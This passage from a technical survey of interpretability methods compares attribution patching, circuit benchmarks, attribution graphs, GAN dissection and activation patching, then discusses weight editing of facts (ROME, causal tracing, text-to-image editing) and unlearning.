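R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|,

which compares the missing term with the linear estimate. In the one-variable case it is 1.5, a clear warning. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. This caught 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which components to check than for rejecting estimates. In GPT-2, one duplicate token head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. It had a score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

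On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) extends this idea by using a few exact patches to learn where the linear estimate tends to be wrong, then correcting the estimates for components it hasn't measured. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so a few well-chosen exact patches can remove most of it.

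### How the methods rank

*MIB* compares methods on four models and four tasks, including indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each method it takes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes the faithfulness

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty),

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and f = 1. A circuit that leaves out heads which hurt performance can have an f above 1. This raises its CPR but counts against it in CMD, so CMD is the better guide to whether the circuit behaves like the model.

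The table gives CMD, where 0 is best, for three cases that nearly all the methods could handle:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
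| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across models and tasks, though plain EAP matched or beat it on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1. Selecting whole components worked badly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. It usually beat a random circuit but not the better attribution methods.

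The poor scores for exact patching in Qwen-2.5 are surprising, since attribution patching only approximates it. *MIB* used fewer examples for exact patching because the method is so slow, which may explain some of the gap. But exact patching also measures each connection with all the others intact, and its scores are then used to predict what happens when most of them are corrupted, a problem that more accurate estimates of single patches won't solve.

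*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One entry, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, it reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Its CMD scores in the three cases above, the only ones it was entered for, were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, which left little room for improvement.

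Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how connections are chosen from them. They dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which optimises the whole selection at once. Their CMD was among the best in most cases, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a different change on the same benchmark, replacing the ordinary gradient with one that treats some of the network's nonlinear operations as fixed.

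### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs also hold nonlinear operations fixed, but they trace the model's computation on a single prompt in much finer detail. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that reproduces the outputs of the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

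Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder changes the model's behaviour. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly.

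With these parts frozen, each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier features. The graph has an arrow from feature s to feature t with the strength

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all the linear paths between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. If two features have activations 2 and 0.5 and weights 1.5 and −1, their arrows are 3 and −0.5, and the input is 2.5.

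A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. Tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so researchers group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows three main paths. Each runs from one of the last three words of the name, through features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, to the output. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are frozen. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

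The added errors guarantee that the graph's output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The graph can still be wrong about how the model produces that output, and Ameisen and colleagues test this by intervention. They change the original model's activations in the direction of one feature, then compare the resulting changes in other features and in the output with the graph's predictions. If the acronym graph is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should weaken the ones for writing "D".

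They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. The predicted effects mostly appeared, but this description leaves open how closely their sizes matched. Some mismatch is likely because a real intervention can change the attention patterns that the graph holds fixed, and larger interventions tend to change them more. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

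## GAN dissection and activation patching compared

GAN dissection and activation patching both overwrite activations partway through a forward pass, then run the later layers on the result. They differ in almost every other choice.

| | GAN dissection | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Channels at chosen places in the image | A head, neuron or layer, usually at a token position |
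| Replacement value | Fixed constants: 0 for off, k for on | The component's own value on a matched input |
| Outcome | Pixels of an object, counted by a segmentation network | Usually the difference between two answers' logits |
| Search for sets | Gradient descent on a mask α | Ranking, greedy search, pruning or a learned mask |
| Question | Can these units make the object appear and disappear? | Does this component carry what differs between the two inputs? |

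### Place, outcome and search

A position in a generator's feature map corresponds to a patch of the generated image, so Bau and colleagues could look for a door in the same place where they had forced the door units on. A language model, however, can read "Eiffel Tower" early in the prompt and produce "Paris" at the end, so attention has to carry the information between token positions. Patching each position at each layer therefore also shows how far the information has travelled, as it did in the experiments on misleading comments in Python programs.

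The outcome measures differ in how much of the output they cover. A segmentation network can count everything in the picture, including the walls and doors that replaced the ablated paintings. A logit difference covers only two chosen answers from the vocabulary, but it comes directly from the model, without a second network that might mislabel something.

Both methods also rescale their results, and the rescaled numbers are easy to confuse. GAN dissection divides by the average amount of the object in unmodified images, while patching divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. In the example network, if x is 0 and 1 equally often, the average y is 3 and the difference between the runs is 6. Patching A and B together gives a score of 1. Forcing them together has an average causal effect (ACE) of 6, which becomes 2 when divided by 3, so a normalised ACE is not a share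 of the effect.

The α search and the learned mask search both blend a unit's activation with a replacement, so they are more alike than they appear in the table. But the α search looks for units that change the picture as much as possible, while the mask search looks for a small set of units that keeps the output close to the full model's.

Vig and colleagues cite a theorem about greedy search. If adding a component never lowers the total, and each component adds less as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. Vig and colleagues point out that their effects don't strictly meet these conditions. The example network doesn't either, since A adds 1 on its own but 4 once B is in the set. The search still worked well in practice. In four sizes of GPT-2, between 4% and 8% of the heads matched the effect of all of them. Greedy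 search took too much computation for neurons, so they ranked the neurons by their separate effects and added them 96 at a time.

### Two constants or a matched value

The arithmetic in the example network would be the same whether y was the number of door pixels or a logit difference, and whether A was a channel or an attention head. But the numbers change with the value that a researcher gives A.

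To compute the ACE of A, we set A to 1 (on) or 0 (off) and compare the resulting values of y. Turning A on instead of off raises y from 0 to 1 when x = 0, and from 2 to 6 when x = 1. The ACE is the mean of these two differences, 1 and 4, which is 2.5. The differences also equal the two patching effects, 1 for denoising and 4 for noising.

The two methods agree this closely only because 0 and 1 are A's values on the two inputs and both inputs are equally common. Suppose the researcher sets k to 3, a value A never reaches by itself. Forcing A on now raises y from 0 to 3 when x = 0, and from 2 to 14 when x = 1. The ACE is 7.5, more than the total effect of 6, although A is only one of the two units that produce that effect.

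| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points restored by denoising | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Points removed by noising | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| ACE with k = 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| ACE with k = 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The ACE of A is 2.5k, so a researcher can make it arbitrarily large by increasing k. Patching leaves no such choice, because the second input determines the replacement value. A patching score can also exceed 1, but this happens because the unpatched components may have an opposing effect on the output. GAN dissection limits the problem by computing k from places where the object is present, which keeps each unit's constant near values that the unit actually takes.

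Unit C scores 0 in every row, whatever value it is given.

Since the ACE needs no second input, it measures how much a unit *can* affect the output. The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures the effect the unit transmits when one particular input is changed to another. These can differ greatly. For example, suppose the example network had a fourth unit that is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, takes the value 1 on some other kind of input, and adds 5 to y when it is on. With k = 1, its ACE is 5, the highest of any single unit. Patching it between x = 0 and x = 1 gives an NIE of 0, because it has the same value in both runs. The unit is therefore relevant to controlling the output, but not to explaining why y rises from 0 to 6.

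Mueller and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of recall, the share of relevant components that a method finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are relevant. Replacing activations with constants gives high recall but low precision, while patching from matched inputs gives high precision but low recall. In their example of subject-verb agreement, patching between "The key" and "The keys" finds only neurons for which a change of grammatical number matters. Ablation might also find a neuron that detects the word "dog", because removing that neuron can make "is" less likely after "dog", but the neuron reveals little about how the model handles agreement in general.

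They add that matched inputs work best when there are just two alternatives, such as singular and plural. This may be part of why constants suited GAN dissection. A church picture without its door could have a wall, a window or a tree in the same place, so it isn't obvious which would be the match.

An ACE can also miss a unit that patching finds, because it averages over inputs. Suppose that

y = A(2B − 1),

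with A and B both equal to x as before. Forcing A on instead of off lowers y by 1 when x = 0 and raises it by 1 when x = 1, so the ACE is 0. Patching A changes y by −1 in either direction.

### Swapping channels between two images

Nothing about image generators requires constants. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, used recorded activations instead, in a procedure they call hybridization:

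1. Generate two images from independent random vectors, and record the channels of one layer in both runs.
2. Rerun the first image, but give a chosen set of channels their values from the second.
3. Let the later layers compute a hybrid image.

This is activation patching in an image generator, except that the two images are not a matched pair and may differ in every respect. Language model researchers would call it resample ablation, but the aim here is to see what the new values add as well as what is lost when the old ones are replaced.

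To measure how much a set of channels matters, Besserve and colleagues average the absolute difference between the hybrid and the first image at each pixel over many random pairs, which gives an influence map. They take absolute values because the direction of the effect can vary from image to image. Their measure would therefore detect A in the network y = A(2B − 1), where A's ACE is 0. In the original example network, A's influence is 1.25, because swapping A changes nothing in the half of random pairs that have the same x and changes y by 1 or 4 in the other half.

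GAN dissection needs labelled concepts to decide which units belong together. Besserve and colleagues instead group channels by their influence maps. They compute a map for each channel, keep the quarter of the pixels where the influence is strongest, and look for a few template shapes that the maps share. In a generator trained on photographs of celebrities, they found three groups, for background, face and hair. Swapping in the face group from a second picture gave the first picture the second person's features and left the hair unchanged. When they repeated the grouping on overlapping subsets of the maps, over 90% of the maps common to both subsets landed in the same group both times. With four groups, the agreement was considerably worse.

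The method probably benefits from being used on cropped portraits, because an influence map averages over images at fixed pixels and the hair in these portraits is always in roughly the same place. Besserve and colleagues prove that their grouping recovers the true groups in a simple network with one hidden layer, but the proof assumes that each group influences some area of the image that no other group does. Trees in church pictures can stand almost anywhere, so tree units would probably be harder to separate this way.

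In two larger generators, swapping channels worked better in two successive layers than in one. Some patching studies similarly intervene on a window of several layers. Besserve and colleagues used one of these generators, BigGAN, which generates images of objects from the ImageNet classes, to mix koalas with teddy bears. One hybrid was a teddy bear in a tree, and another had a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour. Image classifiers disagreed about some hybrids, perhaps because some classifiers rely more on the object and others on the background.

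Besserve and colleagues prefer recorded values because an extreme constant can saturate later neurons and spoil the image. But recorded values that are each ordinary can still form an unusual combination. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the generator could have produced the resulting image without it, which differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. In the example network, swapping only A between different inputs gives y = 1 or y = 2, which never occur in a normal run. Swapping A and B together gives 0 or 6, which both occur in normal runs. An unfaithful intervention may still produce a sensible new image, such as an object against a background it never had in training.

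### Influence and resemblance

The documents only partly support the idea that the language work grew out of the vision work, although the methods are similar enough to suggest it.

Vig and colleagues cite neither GAN dissection nor Besserve and colleagues. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, because their article expands a conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, partly by discussing the causality literature more fully. They take the method from Pearl and from Robins and Greenland. The earlier causal studies of language models that they name all come from language research. In one, from 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to change a model's hidden states and then tested subject-verb agreement. Vig and colleagues also mention a 2019 study by Zhao and Hastie that had already used mediation analysis to interpret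 models, but only simple ones, and without natural direct and indirect effects.

In their 2026 survey, Mueller and colleagues call developments in computer vision influential and give GAN dissection as their example. They credit Vig and colleagues with popularizing such interventions. The survey's authors include David Bau, first author of *GAN Dissection*, and Yonatan Belinkov, one of three equal lead authors of Vig and colleagues' gender bias study. Both are well placed to know what influenced the field, but they are also judging the importance of their own work.

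However, the survey describes the vision work only as a parallel development, and the gender bias study as an application of Pearl's framework and of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation. It also cites a 2017 study of word embeddings by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky that forced neurons on and off, so language researchers already had that idea the year before GAN dissection.

The methods resemble each other largely because they draw on the same ideas from causal inference. Bau and colleagues cite Holland and Pearl for the ACE, Vig and colleagues also cite both, and Besserve and colleagues compare their influence measure to the average treatment effect of a trial. By 2020, there was enough research on causal questions about models for a survey. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) covers work on what a model would have decided with a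 different input or component.

Besserve and colleagues cite GAN dissection and contrast their method with it, which establishes a direct link within the vision work. The only evidence for a link from vision to language is the survey's general statement, since Vig and colleagues don't cite the vision work. They may still have known about it, but nothing in these papers shows that activation patching developed from GAN dissection.

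### What each method can do alone

GAN dissection can try to insert an object at any position in any picture, without needing a source picture that has the object there. For every church, it set the same 20 door units to the same 20 constants. This is convenient for editing images, and it also made the failed attempts to add doors in the sky informative, because the inserted values never varied. In activation patching, changing the source image also changes the inserted values, so a researcher has to control for that separately.

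Setting a component to a constant works less well when the component has no single "on" state. A name mover head in GPT-2 small writes something different for "Mary" than for "John". Averaging its output over many names, as GAN dissection does over many doors, would produce a constant that favours no particular name. Forcing the head to that constant could show that the head is necessary, but not that it copies the right name. Activation patching can show that it does, because it inserts the head's output for one specific name.

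For the same reason, patching can separate different kinds of information within one component, as Wang and colleagues did with name and position in the S-inhibition heads. Setting those heads to zero would have removed both. Patching can also divide a total effect into direct and indirect parts. An ACE cannot do this because there is no total effect to divide without a second input.

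## From locating a mechanism to editing it

An intervention on activations lasts for a single run, so changing a network permanently requires changing its weights. In image generators and language models, researchers have tried editing the weights of the component that interventions showed to produce a behaviour, but a good place to make the edit has often turned out to be elsewhere in the network.

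### A layer as a memory

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, wanted to change a rule that a GAN had learned, such as what it draws on top of a tower, for every picture it would ever generate. They treated one layer's weights as an associative memory, an old idea in which a matrix W stores pairs of keys and values. Multiplying W by a key kᵢ gives approximately the matching value:

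vᵢ ≈ Wkᵢ.

In a generator, a key is the list of numbers a layer receives at one position, and its value is the small patch of features the layer computes from it. Similar parts of different images tend to have similar keys, so changing the value for one tower top's key affects tower tops in general.

The edited matrix W₁ has to give the new value v* for the key k* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. For a linear layer with original weights W₀, the solution is

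W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that occur in ordinary pictures. The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single direction, C⁻¹k*. The new value affects only Λ, which sets how much each row changes.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights (1, 1). Over all stored keys, the squared inputs sum to 9 for the first input and 1 for the second, and the two inputs are uncorrelated. The key (1, 1) gives 2, and we want it to give 12. Then C⁻¹k* is (1/9, 1), Λ is 9, and the new weights are (2, 10). Adding 5 to each weight would also give 12, but the total squared error on the stored keys would be 250 instead of 90. The formula gives a lower error because it mostly changes the weight on the second input, which has smaller values overall in the stored keys.

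Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues found Λ by gradient descent while keeping the direction fixed. A user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places to set the direction. One edit put hats on horses in all poses and took about eight seconds to compute.

When Bau and colleagues edited a church generator to replace domes with spires, the edit changed 92% of dome pixels correctly, compared with 41% for fine-tuning all the weights. The edit also changed the rest of the picture far less than fine-tuning did. Replacing domes with trees was less successful, with 49% of the pixels changed correctly by the edit and 10% by fine-tuning.

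They also compared the edit with zeroing units, using a church generator that sometimes reproduced watermarks from its training photographs. In 1,000 pictures, it drew 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units, chosen much as in GAN dissection, removed all the middle ones but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left 4 and began to alter the buildings. The rank-one edit removed every watermark with little other change, even though its training target was a picture cleaned up by zeroing the 30 units. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the same kind of update to image classifiers.

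### Tracing and editing facts in GPT

In the generator, the user selected what to change and the researchers chose the layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used interventions to look for where a language model recalls a fact, then edited the weights there.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses *causal tracing*, a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method adds noise to "Space Needle", then restores one hidden state (the residual stream at one token and layer) to its value from the uncorrupted run. The resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's tracing effect.

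Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. States near the end of the network also had large effects at the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the answer, but a strong effect so early was a new finding. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

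To test the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a token's state while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. This fits the hypothesis that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), applies the formula from the image generator to the second weight matrix of one MLP layer. The key is the activation of the MLP's neurons at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different random openings. The value is an MLP output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model predict the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the subject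 as the same kind of thing.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements for the model to learn. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the correct one, for the edited statement and for paraphrases of it. For related subjects, it gives the percentage of cases in which the correct answer was still more probable.

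| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the edit) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Almost every method could teach the model the statement itself, but only ROME also worked on paraphrases without spreading the new answer to many related subjects. When Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at other tokens and layers, it worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with generalisation highest around layer 18. They took this agreement with the tracing results as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

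### Tracing effects and edit success

The agreement was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether it also holds for individual facts. If it does, editing layer 5 should work better for a fact that tracing places in layer 5 than for one it places in layer 17.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already knew. For each fact and layer, they recorded the largest tracing effect at any token, as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They then edited the same layer with ROME and computed a rewrite score,

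(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If the edit raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the score across layers:

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
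|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changes | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others.

But the result does not depend on ROME's high scores. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variance, but tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar with other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL.

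The editing problem most like causal tracing was "fact forcing", in which the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing effects predicted success best on this problem when the edit was a form of fine-tuning, but they still added only about 3 points. Even then, always editing an early or middle MLP layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

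### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Tracing keeps the weights fixed and asks which activations carry the information that the model needs for its answer. Editing asks where new weights could change the answer. The example network has different answers to these two questions. Its output is y = A + 2B + 3AB, and unit C copies the input but has no effect on y. Suppose we want y to be 0 when x = 1, instead of 6. Any one of three changes to the output formula will do it:

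| Unit whose outgoing weight changes | New formula | y at x = 1 | Effect of noising the unit in the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y = −5A + 2B + 3AB | 0 | −4 |
| B | y = A − 4B + 3AB | 0 | −5 |
| C | y = A + 2B + 3AB − 6C | 0 | 0 |

C already tracks the input, so an edit only has to connect C to the output. ROME similarly changes the output weights of the MLP's neurons and leaves their activations alone.

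Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind for GPT-J, in which information builds up in the residual stream over many layers and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." However, they find it surprising that an edit can work at so many points, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

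Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, the layer where tracing finds a fact should not matter much, as long as the edit is in the middle range. This conjecture defends their account of the model better than it defends their use of successful edits to confirm that account. It also doesn't explain why ROME could edit layer 6 of GPT-J to change facts that tracing placed outside the middle range, many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

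Tracing did help in choosing the token. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues point this out, adding that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. They dispute only that researchers can use tracing to choose which layer to edit, not that it measures where the model carries factual information.

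Successfully editing a mechanism at a location is also weak evidence that the mechanism is there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) adapts methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit of the internal representations at a given location. In one case where such edits seemed to give strong evidence for a location, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. A successful edit at one location therefore needs to be compared with attempts at others. In the example network, all three edits succeed, so none of them shows which units produced the original output.

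### Text-to-image models

In Stable Diffusion, tracing did identify the right layer to edit. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied the model's two main parts, the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and the UNet, which uses those vectors while removing noise from the image. They added noise to the embedding of a phrase such as "Van Gogh", restored one layer at a time, and used the CLIP model to score how well the image matched the original prompt.

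In the UNet, many layers could restore the picture, and which layers could do so differed for styles, objects, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore it, at the subject's last token. Basu and colleagues edited that layer with a close variant of the key-value formula that penalises changes to the weights instead of requiring an exact match to the new value. Each edit took less than a second and could remove a style or object or update a fact. Editing any of the other eleven self-attention layers instead hardly changed the pictures.

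This contrasts with GPT-J, where ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Knowing the right layer is far more useful when editing the others doesn't work. The test also differed because the text encoder had the same critical layer for every kind of content, so Basu and colleagues did not have to predict which layer would suit which fact.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single critical layer in the text encoders of two newer models, SD-XL (a larger version of Stable Diffusion) and DeepFloyd. Such a layer appeared only in models with just one text encoder, a CLIP model.

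They therefore tried a different intervention, LocoGen, in the UNet's cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the picture. A few neighbouring layers receive the prompt "a house in the style of a painting", while all the others receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the Van Gogh style disappears, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough to control style. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. People comparing pictures from before and after the intervention confirmed the change in 92.6% of judgements.

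In the 2023 tracing experiments, the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion had seemed unimportant because restoring one of them did not repair an image made from a damaged prompt. Changing the prompt that a few of these layers received, however, was enough to remove a style. This second intervention is much closer to the edit that Basu and colleagues wanted to make, which changes how the same layers process the prompt. Their edits to these few layers worked in the Stable Diffusion models and SD-XL, and gave better results than editing every cross-attention layer.

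The edits failed in DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found controlling layers there. Those layers varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, in which tokens after the subject also carry information about it. Their edit used only the subject's last token, so it missed some of the information about the subject that the UNet receives.

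### Recent results on choosing a layer

Later studies of language models mostly support Hase and colleagues, but not in every model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models also found that the choice of layer predicts editing success better than tracing does. It proposes using gradients for both the old and the new fact to choose the layer.

Tracing can also identify a different layer when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The last prompt could equally continue with "France" or "Europe", so the model may not process all three in the same way. These are single examples, but if the traced layer depends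 on the phrasing, it is a poor guide to where to make an edit that should hold for every phrasing.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and edit success were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (ρ = 0.98) but only weakly in Dream (ρ = 0.33). Tracing, gradients and ablation gave consistent results about which layers were important in both models, so unreliable localization probably doesn't explain the weak correlation in Dream. Edits in Dream also worked well at many layers with small tracing effects, which would be expected if edits can override information from elsewhere in the model.

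Even the result for LLaDA is compatible with the findings in GPT-J, because a correlation across layers does not show that tracing can distinguish between facts. The same applies to *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which found that layers and words with larger tracing effects generally gave better edits. Edits worked best at the subject's first word in the audio encoder and at its last word in the language model.

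Tracing may therefore be a reasonable way to choose which layers to edit by default in an unfamiliar model. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on Gemma 3 that suggests the gain can be modest. Editing the traced layers instead of the last three raised one generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered one score for preserving other knowledge from 19.8 to 17.4. Choosing layers separately for each input gave scores of 76.3 and 19.7.

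Researchers still differ in how they choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect, and reports that the peak effect in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. *CounterMoral* (2026) skips the tracing and uses a software library's default layer for ROME. For fine-tuning, the earlier result with the robot model MolmoBot is some evidence for localisation.

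### Side effects of an edit

A rank-one edit changes the layer's output for a key k by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is zero only when k is orthogonal to C⁻¹k*. In the layer with two inputs, the edit was meant for the key (1, 1), but it also raised the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 10. Using C limits these side effects on average, but they can still occur for a particular subject. *Moir* adds constraints to its edits because the weights in traced layers do not store facts in isolation.

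ROME's score for related subjects fell only from 78.1 to 75.4, but Meng and colleagues found other drawbacks. They had 15 volunteers compare ROME's text with text from a model fine-tuned under a limit on weight changes. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent, which the automatic measure did not show. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

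An edited model can also generate made-up details that fit the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Generalisation requires some changes of this kind, since a doctor would have had different colleagues, but these details are false and the edit did not specify them.

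*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one structure of ROME's update can reveal which layer was edited, and that the edited weight matrix can reveal which relation the edit changed, such as a person's profession.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous instructions. One approach, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls mechanistic unlearning, uses probes or path patching to find the parts of a model that look up a fact, then fine-tunes only those parts. But *SoK* (2025), another survey, reports controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked just as well.

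Edits that do equally well on a test of the model's answers may not have removed the knowledge. In the example network, the edit to C brings y down to 0 but leaves A and B unchanged, and ablating C in the edited network restores the old output of 6. Something similar may happen in language models. *LACUNA* (2026) cites work showing that unlearning can be reversed and that current measures fail to detect this. To remove the information, an edit must change the weights that hold it, even though an edit almost anywhere can change the answer.

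To find out whether localisation helps with removal, researchers need to know where the knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* points out that they cannot use another attribution method as the reference, since a good score would then show only that two methods agree. It provides a testbed in which the knowledge's location is known down to individual parameters. Results may not carry over to facts learned in ordinary training, because those facts could be spread across more of the model. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of which parameters to update, and also considers whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds.

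## Intervening on directions instead of single units

Replacing a unit's activation is a good test of a concept only if the network represents the concept in that unit. Many concepts are spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other things, so ablating one unit leaves most of the concept intact and damages something else. In such cases, a *direction* across many units is a better target.

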